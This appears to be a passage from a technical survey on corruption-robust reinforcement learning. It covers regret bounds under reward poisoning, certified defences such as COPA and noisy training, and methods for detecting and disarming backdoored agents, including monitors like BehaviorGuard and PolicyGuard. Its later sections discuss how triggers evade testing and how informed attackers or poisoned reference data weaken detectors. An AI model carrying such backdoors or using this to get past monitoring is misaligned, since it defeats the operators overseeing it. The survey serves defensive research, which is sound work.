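Corruption adds little to the possible loss until C reaches about √T, but beyond that it accounts for most of that loss. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an earlier bound that grows with C². When C is 1,000, the C² term is a million, which is the maximum possible loss over these episodes.

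The improvement comes from giving less weight to records from poorly explored parts of the environment, where few genuine records could contradict a false one. The learner discounts these records more heavily when the expected level of corruption is higher.

An offline learner can't gather more experience where it has few records, so its loss depends on how well the dataset covers the environment. With T trajectories (recorded episodes) and an amount of corruption C, the loss is of order 1/√T + C/T when coverage is good. For 10,000 trajectories and a C of 100, both terms are 0.01. Halving the measure of coverage doubles the corruption term, and Ye and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid a term of nearly this size. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound on the loss for a dataset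 that covers only the best policy, but its learner must know the amount of corruption.

Bounds based on the share of corrupted data can be much weaker. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) proves a bound on the loss that grows with the square root of the share when the data doesn't cover everything. For a share of 1 per cent, the square root is 10 per cent. The known lower bounds grow only in proportion to the share and assume full coverage, so they don't settle whether the square root is necessary.

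### Why some loss is unavoidable

The basic argument compares two environments that look the same to the learner. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) applies it to a related problem, in which a seller learns what price to charge. Suppose an item is worth 0.5 to buyers in one market and 1 in another, where an adversary turns the first C sales at prices above 0.5 into refusals. A seller who tries such prices more than C times loses more than 0.5 · C in the first market, where every refusal is genuine. A seller who stops sooner never discovers the higher value in the second market and loses 0.5 in nearly every later round. No selling strategy can avoid both losses.

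For reinforcement learners, Ye and colleagues constructed environments in which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

(H − 2) · (d − 1) · C / 64

where H is the number of steps in an episode and d the number of features that describe the environment. With ten steps and nine features, this is exactly C. The limit applies even if the learner knows C in advance.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) proves that if an attacker can rewrite a fixed share of the episodes, no algorithm can reliably reduce the gap between its policy and the best one below an amount proportional to that share, even with infinite data.

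A learner that doesn't know C must choose how much corruption to prepare for. The learner of Ye and colleagues can use a chosen tolerance in place of C. Regret is then at most of order √T plus the tolerance, as long as the actual corruption stays below the tolerance. If corruption exceeds it, the guarantee no longer holds. With a million episodes and the other factors set to 1, a tolerance of 1,000 limits regret to 2,000, while a tolerance of 50,000 raises the limit to 51,000 even if nobody tampers. The pricing study proves that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in its own setting. If a seller who doesn't know C loses a total of R without corruption, an adversary can use corruption of only 2R to make the loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

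The same trade-off helps explain why Rangi and colleagues found that an attack needs roughly √T of interference to succeed against every efficient learner. Their proof uses the 2021 algorithm whose bound grows with C². If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and the learner can't follow a bad policy in most episodes.

Without any limit on C, useful guarantees mostly disappear. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports that the best possible regret against an adversary who fully controls rewards and dynamics is of order √((|S| · |A|)^H · T), relative to policies that can use the whole history. With ten states, two actions and ten-step episodes, this expression equals 3.2 million times √T.

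### Restrictions that stop an attacker

Some restrictions on an attacker make it impossible to impose a target policy, however long the attack lasts. Rangi and colleagues prove this with an environment that has two states, A and B, and two-step episodes. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and moving earns 1 in either state. The attacker wants the learner always to stay, must keep rewards between 0 and 1, and does not change the feedback for target actions.

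A learner that starts in A and obeys earns 0.25 twice, for a total of 0.5. If it instead moves to B and then stays there, it still earns 0.6 even when the attacker cuts the reward for the move to 0. Disobeying therefore earns more, and no permitted change in rewards can prevent this.

An attacker who can only replace actions fails in the same environment. They can turn the learner's move into a stay, but the learner then earns 0.5, the same as it would have earned by following the target policy, so that policy never becomes strictly better. The guarantee of success for action-only attacks in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise covers only a restricted class of target policies.

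These results suggest that reward clipping and protection of the action channel work best together, since an attacker who can change both rewards and actions can impose any target policy. The proofs also assume that the attacker leaves target actions alone, so they don't cover an attacker willing to interfere on nearly every step, although a monitor would have far more interference to detect in that case.

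### A vote among separately trained policies

Developers can seldom calculate the constants and measures of the environment that regret bounds contain, but they can compute a number called a certificate for a particular trained agent. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, introduced the first certificates for offline reinforcement learners whose training trajectories an attacker may have rewritten. They chose the offline setting partly because an earlier proof had shown that, in linear environments, offline learners are strictly harder to protect than online ones.

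COPA uses a fixed rule to assign each trajectory to one part of the dataset, based only on the trajectory's own content. It trains a separate policy on each part, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one part, and so at most one vote. If action a has n_a votes, the number of changes that the decision can tolerate is

K = (n_a − the largest n_a′ + 1[a′ wins a tie]) / 2, rounded down

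where the term in square brackets adds 1 to a rival's votes if a fixed tie-breaking rule favours the rival.

Suppose nine policies control a car by voting, and six vote to brake, two to steer and one to accelerate. Corrupting one policy can move a vote from braking to steering, which reduces braking's lead by two. After two such changes, the vote is tied at 4 to 4. If ties go to braking, the decision tolerates (6 − 2)/2 = 2 changes. If ties go to steering, the second change would alter the decision, so it tolerates only (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5, which rounds down to 1.

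Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one change. Replacing one counts as two, because it removes a trajectory from one part and may add its substitute to another, which can affect two votes. A developer who has only the suspect dataset can still use the calculation, because the certificate covers every dataset within K changes of that one, including the clean dataset if the attacker made no more than K changes.

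The number of policies limits how many changes to the dataset the certificate can cover. With 50 policies, even a unanimous decision is certified against at most 25 changes, however large the dataset is. Using more policies raises this limit but leaves each with less training data.

Some decisions are close even without an attack, so COPA can add up the policies' votes over several recent states. This assumes that the right action seldom changes from one moment to the next. In an example by Wu and colleagues, six policies split 3 to 3 on the current state, so one corrupted policy could reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, the totals are 36 to 6. Each corrupted policy can reduce this lead of 30 by at most 14, so the decision can withstand two of them.

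In experiments with 50 policies, voting over several states helped in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, where a good action tends to stay good from one state to the next. Voting on the current state alone was often better in Breakout and a motorway-driving task. The method tolerated the most poisoning in Freeway and the least in Breakout.

COPA can also certify the agent's return by searching every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. The search works only in deterministic environments, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The search therefore covered only 400 of the usual 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout.

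### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions by using differential privacy. This technique adds random noise to training so that a few records can change the probability of any outcome only slightly. Its inventors meant it to hide whether a person's data was in a dataset, but the same property limits what a poisoner can achieve. If J is the average return after clean training, then after poisoning

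average return ≥ e^(−κ) · (J − b · δ)

where b is the highest possible return, δ is a small probability and κ grows with the number of altered records. When δ is negligible, the guarantee is half the clean return at a κ of 0.69.

The researchers trained 50 noisy policies for each task. To certify single decisions, they compared how often the policies chose each action, much as COPA counts votes. The table gives results for DQN learners, with datasets of 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. The last column is the average number of changed trajectories a decision tolerates.

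| Game | Training | Return without an attack | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | No certificate |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | No certificate |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | High noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

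Noisy training tolerated nearly six times as many changes as COPA in Freeway but only 15 per cent more in Breakout, with about the same return as COPA in both games. The paper's claim of a fivefold improvement refers to the largest number of changes tolerated at any step, which is a poor guide to a typical decision. Noise can also sharply reduce the return. With another algorithm, C51, high noise cut it from 389 to 103 in Breakout.

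For total return, Liu and colleagues certified that a Freeway agent would keep at least half its performance with 7.17 per cent of its 976 trajectories poisoned, or about 70. For Breakout, the figure was 2.05 per cent, or about 75. They quote 0.008 per cent for COPA on Freeway and 0.0075 per cent on Breakout. But 0.008 per cent of 976 trajectories is less than one, so the COPA figure probably refers to a larger dataset, in which case the percentages exaggerate the difference between the methods.

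They also certified Half Cheetah, a task with continuous movements that COPA can't handle. Noise reduced the return on this task from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5. All these certificates rely on estimates from a limited number of policies and test runs, and hold with a stated confidence of 99.9 per cent, while COPA's involve no such uncertainty.

Three certificates cover other kinds of learning, but none gives a certified attack size for a reinforcement learner. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from voting classifiers by analysing how each one learns, but it covers only false labels. Its gains are largest when the training data is split into few parts. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting to a language model's choice of each token.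 *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) writes the attack, the training and the final test as a single optimisation problem, whose solution shows whether any permitted attack succeeds.

### Protecting the return and preventing a target policy

A limit on regret can also restrict a target policy, provided that the policy performs badly. If it loses g per episode compared with the best policy, then

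episodes on the target policy ≤ regret limit / g

If the limit is 11,000 over a million episodes and g is 0.2, the learner can follow the target in at most 55,000 episodes, or 5.5 per cent. If g is only 0.01, the formula gives 1.1 million episodes, which is more than the total and so no restriction. A recommendation system could therefore keep almost all its return and still favour one supplier's products.

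Regret must also be measured in the uncorrupted environment. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* describes a bound of order √T + C against the best policy in the corrupted environment. A learner could satisfy that bound by adopting the attacker's policy, as in the attacks on adversarial bandits. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves that the corruption term grows only with √C when the best action is clearly better than the others. This shows more protection than a term that grows with C only if both bounds define regret the same way.

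A backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary use doesn't affect ordinary return, so a guarantee about that return doesn't restrict it. A certificate for single decisions can help, because the agent can count the votes for each action whatever it observes, including a trigger that nobody knew about. If the winning action's lead is large enough relative to the amount of poisoning, the agent takes the same action it would have taken after clean training.

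This protection assumes that the attacker altered only a few trajectories. The Freeway trajectories average about 2,050 steps, so an attack that altered a random 0.3 per cent of steps would change about six steps in each trajectory and affect nearly all 976 of them. No certificate in the table covers that many. Certificates therefore suit a dataset with many independent contributors, one of whom is malicious, better than a compromised simulator or training machine.

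The methods also differ in what they cost to run:

| Method | Return lost without an attack | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Banihashem and colleagues | Half in the example with rewards of 0 and 1, none if the limit on ε is low enough | One linear program, for small environments with known dynamics |
| Ye and colleagues | Depends on the chosen tolerance | A search through all candidate models in every episode |
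| Wu and colleagues | 18% in Freeway, 15% in Breakout | 50 policies, plus an exponential search to certify the return |
| Liu and colleagues | 16–20% in Freeway, 5–30% in Breakout | 50 noisy policies, plus 500 test runs to certify the return |

The 50 policies in COPA can train at the same time, each on about a fiftieth of the data, so training need not take much longer than usual. But the agent has to run all 50 for every decision, which could be a problem for a small robot that must react quickly. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their search is inefficient for complicated environments and leave a practical version to future work.

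## Finding and disarming backdoors in trained agents

A team that obtains a finished agent can't protect the agent's training. The team has the policy, though perhaps only as a service that takes observations and returns actions. It may also have some records of the agent behaving normally, or a simulator it trusts. Depending on what is available, the team can clean observations before the agent receives them, look for the trigger before deployment, or monitor the agent while it works.

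### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

A test can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears during it. If a trigger would appear by chance in one episode out of a million, a tester who runs 1,000 episodes has about one chance in a thousand of encountering it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained a normal agent and a backdoored one to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Over 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time.

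Random inputs don't help much either. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) tried random actions against agents triggered by a sequence of another party's actions. With up to 1,000 episodes per search, only 3 per cent of searches found a working trigger for a two-legged runner, and 1 to 2 per cent did so in a simulated mobile network. For a four-legged runner, 59 per cent did, probably because that body has fewer ways to move.

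A tester who saw the triggered action might still not recognise it as wrong, because reinforcement learning has no labels giving the correct action at each step. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the triggered action earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while the correct action earns nothing at first and then 1 on every later step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the correct action is worth 99 and the triggered one 1, but the triggered action looks better to a tester who sees only the immediate reward.

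### Removing the trigger from the observation

Bharti and colleagues' defence, state sanitisation, changes the observations the policy receives and leaves the policy itself unchanged. The user first runs the agent in an environment known to be free of triggers and records its observations. Each observation is a list of D numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and can be treated as a point in D-dimensional space. Clean observations vary a lot in some directions of this space and hardly at all in others. The defence projects every later observation onto the "safe subspace", which is formed by the d directions with the most variation.

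Suppose an observation has two numbers, and in clean runs the first varies widely while the second stays at 0. A trigger that adds 5 to the second number turns (3, 0) into (3, 5). Projection turns this back into (3, 0), so the agent acts as if there were no trigger.

The defence comes with a guarantee:

V\* − V(defended) ≤ L / (1 − γ)² · √(λ_(d+1) + … + λ_D) + ε

Here V\* is the value of the best policy without an attack, and V(defended) is the value of the defended agent while the attacker uses the trigger. L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change when the observation changes. The λ terms are the variances of clean observations in the discarded directions, and ε is the error from having a limited number of clean observations.

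The proof divides the loss into three parts. Discarding some directions causes a small loss even without an attack, which gives the square-root term. The trigger adds no loss after an exact projection, because the theorem assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. The last part, ε, arises because the defender can only estimate the safe subspace.

The guarantee can be very weak for agents that plan far ahead. With L at 1 and γ at 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is 10,000. A total discarded variance of 0.0001 allows a loss of 100, which is the highest value any policy can have when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the same variance allows a loss of 1 out of a possible 10. The number of clean observations needed grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many for the same ε.

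*ORAN-DEFEND* tested projection against versions of four attacks, TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept, on a program that controls a mobile network. Projection restored all the lost return under every attack when the triggers satisfied the theorem's assumption. When they didn't, it restored everything under BadRL but at most 22 per cent under the other three. A neural network trained to reconstruct clean observations restored 95 to 100 per cent in the tests where the triggers broke the assumption, though without a comparable guarantee. Published attacks have defeated some trigger-based defences, including state sanitisation in tests by Vyas and colleagues.

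Because projection changes every observation, it can also lower the agent's ordinary score. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that it cut the score on Breakout from 445 to 212 with no trigger present. Chen, Chin and colleagues used shorter Breakout episodes and found a smaller drop, from 22.9 to 21.5. Projection is also slow with large images. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 1,000 episodes took 77 minutes with projection and 14 minutes without it.

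### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining

Three methods from before 2026 try to identify the trigger and then train the backdoor out of the policy. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) addresses competitive games in which an opponent's moves are the trigger, as in BACKDOORL. It trains a second agent to maximise the negative of the suspect agent's reward. If this agent finds moves that make the suspect's performance collapse, PolicyCleanse treats them as a likely trigger and retrains the suspect to resist them.

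*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the trigger by solving an optimisation problem, then removes the backdoor in a clean environment, without prior knowledge of the attack. It needs the agent's value network, which a supplier may not hand over. SHINE (2024) also reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, but it can work in an environment where triggers appear.

In the Atari tests by Yu and colleagues, the whole repair process took 1.3 hours with BIRD and 6.75 hours with SHINE, including 1,000 test episodes. Yu and colleagues report high scores for SHINE, but Chen, Chin and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published performance, even with the official code and help from its first author.

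### Monitoring neurons and action probabilities

A monitor raises an alarm when the agent behaves unusually, so defenders can use one without knowing what the trigger looks like. Vyas and colleagues monitored the network's neurons by first running an agent for 10,000 episodes without triggers and recording the normal range of activity for 64 neurons. Their detector counts how many of these neurons have activity outside the normal range and raises an alarm if the count is too high. The best version detected 92 per cent of episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3 per cent of those without one.

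Vyas and colleagues compared nine detectors, each with 80 possible alarm thresholds, on episodes that included triggers. A real defender has no such episodes to use when choosing a detector and threshold, so the detector might do worse in practice. A 3 per cent false-alarm rate is also a problem when triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, 100,000 episodes would produce 92 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones.

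BehaviorGuard, the method of Yu and colleagues, monitors the probabilities that the agent gives to its actions. From clean runs, the defender calculates the average probability μ_k of each action k and its standard deviation σ_k. The "drift" at each later step is

drift = ½ · Σ ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²

where p_k is the current probability of action k. Suppose an agent has two actions, each with an average probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities at some step are 0.6 and 0.4, the drift is 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 16.

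BehaviorGuard scores a whole episode by combining its average drift with the share of steps whose drift would be rare in clean runs. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than 95 per cent of clean scores, so about one clean episode in 20 should cause a false alarm.

BehaviorGuard can also intervene while the agent is running. If high drift persists, it replaces about half of the agent's actions with the action that was most common at the same point in clean episodes. The table shows average scores in Atari games and win rates in competitive games. The Atari backdoors came from TrojDRL and the competitive-game backdoors from BACKDOORL.

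| Game | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard | Trigger, SHINE | Trigger, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 | 571 | 404 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 | 952 | 653 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 | not tested | 1,631 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 17.9 | not tested |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% | 35.8% | 29.3% |
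| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% | 45.2% | 42.4% |

BehaviorGuard recovered nearly all the lost performance in every game, and it took 35 minutes in total on Atari, much less than BIRD or SHINE. SHINE scored higher in Breakout and Space Invaders, so Yu and colleagues overstate the results when they claim that BehaviorGuard consistently surpasses earlier methods. In two cooperative tasks attacked with a method called MARNet, BehaviorGuard raised the win rate from 22 to 97 per cent in one and from 36 to 94 per cent in the other.

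These recoveries may not carry over to less repetitive tasks, because the replacement action depends on how many steps have passed and ignores the current state. This may be good enough in an Atari game that unfolds in much the same way each time, but a car's decision to brake has to depend on its current surroundings. In Breakout, the defended agents also scored higher under attack than undefended agents did with no trigger, so the replacement actions may be unusually good moves in that game.

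Yu and colleagues also measured recovery as the share of the lost performance that a defence restores:

recovery = (defended − attacked) / (normal − attacked)

For an attack that keeps its rewards within limits, as Q-Incept does, average recovery (where 1 means full recovery) was 1.09 with BehaviorGuard, 0.72 with SHINE and 0.64 with BIRD. For triggers spread over several steps in single-agent games, the figures were 0.98, 0.88 and 0.74, respectively.

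Researchers often measure detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. BehaviorGuard's AUC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games. In the three competitive games, it detected 88 to 92 per cent of triggered episodes with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

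In the competitive games, detection fell to between 45 and 52 per cent unless the method also measured how quickly the drift changes. Backdoors made drift more varied in Breakout but less varied in Sumo, where a normal agent already has to respond to many different moves. A defender would therefore have to know which kind of change to expect in a particular environment, although Yu and colleagues call drift a universal clue.

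They also report that backdoored agents show signs of drift even without the trigger. Recognising this drift requires a baseline from a clean agent, as does the sharpness test in *Angel or Demon*, but detecting a trigger while it is in use requires only clean runs of the suspect agent.

### Searching for triggers by planning

Plan2Cleanse, by Chen, Chin and colleagues, searches for triggers in a simulator, so it doesn't need clean recordings. It sends observations to the agent and receives its actions, but doesn't inspect or change its weights. The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method also used in programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of actions that an opponent, or another party in the environment, could take. The simulator plays out a branch, which scores highly if the suspect agent does badly.

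The score of an opponent's action a in state s has the same form as the Bellman equation, but with the sign of the agent's reward reversed:

score(s, a) = −(agent's reward) + γ · (highest score found for the next action)

High scores pass back up the tree, and the search spends more time near the actions that led to them. It keeps trying random actions in case a worse sequence lies elsewhere. Finally, it replays each candidate to check that the failure happens reliably.

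The table shows how often a search of up to 1,000 episodes found at least one working trigger. Chen, Chin and colleagues trained ten backdoored agents for each environment and repeated the search from 500 random starting points.

| Environment | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged runner | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Two-legged runner | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
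| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The limit of 1,000 episodes partly explains PolicyCleanse's lower results. Its original paper reported about 80 per cent for the two-legged runner after 3,000 episodes. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in agents without a backdoor. This check matters because an opponent can also make a normal agent fail by exploiting ordinary weaknesses. In every environment, the triggers Plan2Cleanse found were 21 to 33 per cent closer to the implanted trigger than normal action sequences were, so the search seems to find something related to the backdoor, though not an exact copy of the trigger.

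A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In the hardest mobile-network setting, more than a quarter of searches found nothing, although every agent had a backdoor. If searches were independent, three searches of the same agent would all fail only about 2 per cent of the time. But detection rates varied widely between agents, so repeating the search may help little with agents whose backdoors are hardest to find.

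After deployment, Plan2Cleanse checks for actions close to the triggers it has found. When it detects one, it simulates several responses over the next few steps and chooses the one with the highest predicted return. Otherwise the agent acts as usual, so its ordinary performance doesn't change.

For the two-legged runner, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent, above the 47.0 per cent of a benign agent. The comparison with the benign agent is not entirely fair, because only the defended agent could look ahead in a simulator. Some of the gain may come from better planning in general. For the four-legged runner, Plan2Cleanse achieved a win rate of 31.3 per cent, below PolicyCleanse's 40.3 per cent. In the mobile network, the defended agent delivered more than 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the 12.1 of a benign one.

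Chen, Chin and colleagues adapted the method to Atari games by covering one part of the screen at a time and checking whether the agent's choice changes. The backdoors came from SleeperNets. In Pong, where they stopped each game after one point, the method raised the average score under attack from 0.03 to 0.95, compared with 1 without an attack. In Breakout it raised the score from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 without an attack, and so recovered 64 per cent of the loss. State sanitisation recovered 78 per cent in the same test but needed clean data.

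Looking ahead can take a lot of computation. Each intervention for the two-legged runner took about 2,000 simulated steps. The mobile network needed only 50, and a decision took 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that application.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a step is

*PolicyGuard* needs clean runs but uses only the agent's states and actions, so it can monitor an agent whose action probabilities are hidden. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance measuring its uncertainty. The variance is low near the examples the model was fitted to and rises with distance from them.

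With one reference example and no noise, the variance is

variance = 1 − e^(−distance²)

where the distance is in units that the model learns. At a distance of 0.5 the variance is 0.22, and at a distance of 2 it is 0.98. PolicyGuard uses many reference points and measures distance between summaries of the agent's recent history, which a neural network produces. If a trigger makes the agent do something it never did in clean runs, the variance should rise.

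The model learns from complete episodes, but during deployment the rest of the episode hasn't happened yet. PolicyGuard therefore joins the history so far to the endings of many clean episodes (about 64 were enough) and calculates the variance for each combination. It averages the middle half of the results so that a few unsuitable endings don't distort the score.

The experiments covered TrojDRL backdoors in three Atari games and BACKDOORL backdoors in four competitive games. Backdoored agents usually took at least seven bad steps before failing in Atari and ten in the competitive games, so the tests used only the first four steps after the trigger, when a warning could still help. PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.856 in Atari and 0.859 in the competitive games. SHINE averaged 0.819 and 0.796, and had to wait for the episode to end. STRIP, a defence adapted from image classifiers, reached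 0.900 in Atari but needed the agent's action probabilities.

The results against Q-Incept give a better idea of how PolicyGuard would work in practice:

| Game | AUC | Triggered steps detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.843 | 75.3% | 10.1% |
| Breakout | 0.864 | 79.6% | 9.7% |

With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent per step, a normal episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms. A human operator couldn't take over every time. PolicyGuard doesn't act on its alarms, so a developer would have to add a response that does little harm when the alarm is false.

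*PolicyGuard* includes a theorem that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than clean ones. But the theorem assumes that triggered behaviour lies further from the reference points than clean behaviour, which is most of what a defender would want to know. The proof also assumes that a greater distance from every reference point always increases the variance, which is true with one reference point but not always with several. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem.

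*PolicyGuard* also tested attackers who knew about the detector. In two competitive games, their backdoors began to work only when the poisoning rate exceeded 40 per cent. Above that rate, the agent won less often without the trigger and the uncertainty rose well above normal. The detector had an AUC of 0.837 against an informed attack on Breakout. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the strategies that the defence's own designers tried.

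### Clean reference data and untested attacks

Nearly all these defences compare the suspect agent with something the defender believes to be clean:

| Defence | What the defender needs | What the defence produces |
|---|---|---|
| State sanitisation | Clean observations | A cleaned observation at each step |
| PolicyCleanse | The weights and a simulator | A likely trigger and a retrained policy |
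| BIRD | The weights, the value network and a clean environment | A likely trigger and a retrained policy |
| SHINE | The weights and an environment, possibly with triggers | A likely trigger and a retrained policy |
| Neuron detector | Neuron activity and clean episodes | An alarm for each episode |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities and clean episodes | An alarm and replacement actions |
| Plan2Cleanse | The agent's actions and a simulator | Likely triggers and replacement actions |
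| PolicyGuard | States, actions and clean episodes | An alarm for each step |

If the simulator is malicious, as in Daze, runs that the defender records as clean may contain triggers. The defence then learns to treat triggered behaviour as normal. *ORAN-DEFEND* measured this effect by contaminating 10 per cent of the reference data. Projection still worked when the triggers satisfied the theorem's assumption. In tests where they did not, recovery under BadRL fell from 99.9 per cent to zero. Plan2Cleanse needs no clean recordings, but it still relies on the simulator to give the correct result of each action.

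A defender could collect reference data somewhere else, and Bharti and colleagues suggest driving a suspect car for a few days in a closed test facility. This would suit their method better than PolicyGuard, whose experiments used 20,000 clean episodes. If each episode took a minute, a real robot would have to run continuously for about two weeks to collect that many.

Data from a test site may also differ from what the agent encounters in use. PolicyGuard's detection got much worse when random noise in the observations exceeded a moderate level. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard may need new baselines when opponents or policies change. A monitor can't easily distinguish an unfamiliar but harmless situation from a trigger, so a defender who relaxes the alarm to allow for new situations will miss more attacks.

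Good results on known attacks don't show that a defence will stop a new one. Most of the backdoors in these tests came from a few published methods, especially TrojDRL and BACKDOORL, and none came from Daze. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to BehaviorGuard for future work. The tests of BehaviorGuard, Plan2Cleanse and PolicyGuard took place entirely in simulation, so they don't show how often a real robot's sensors would cause false alarms.
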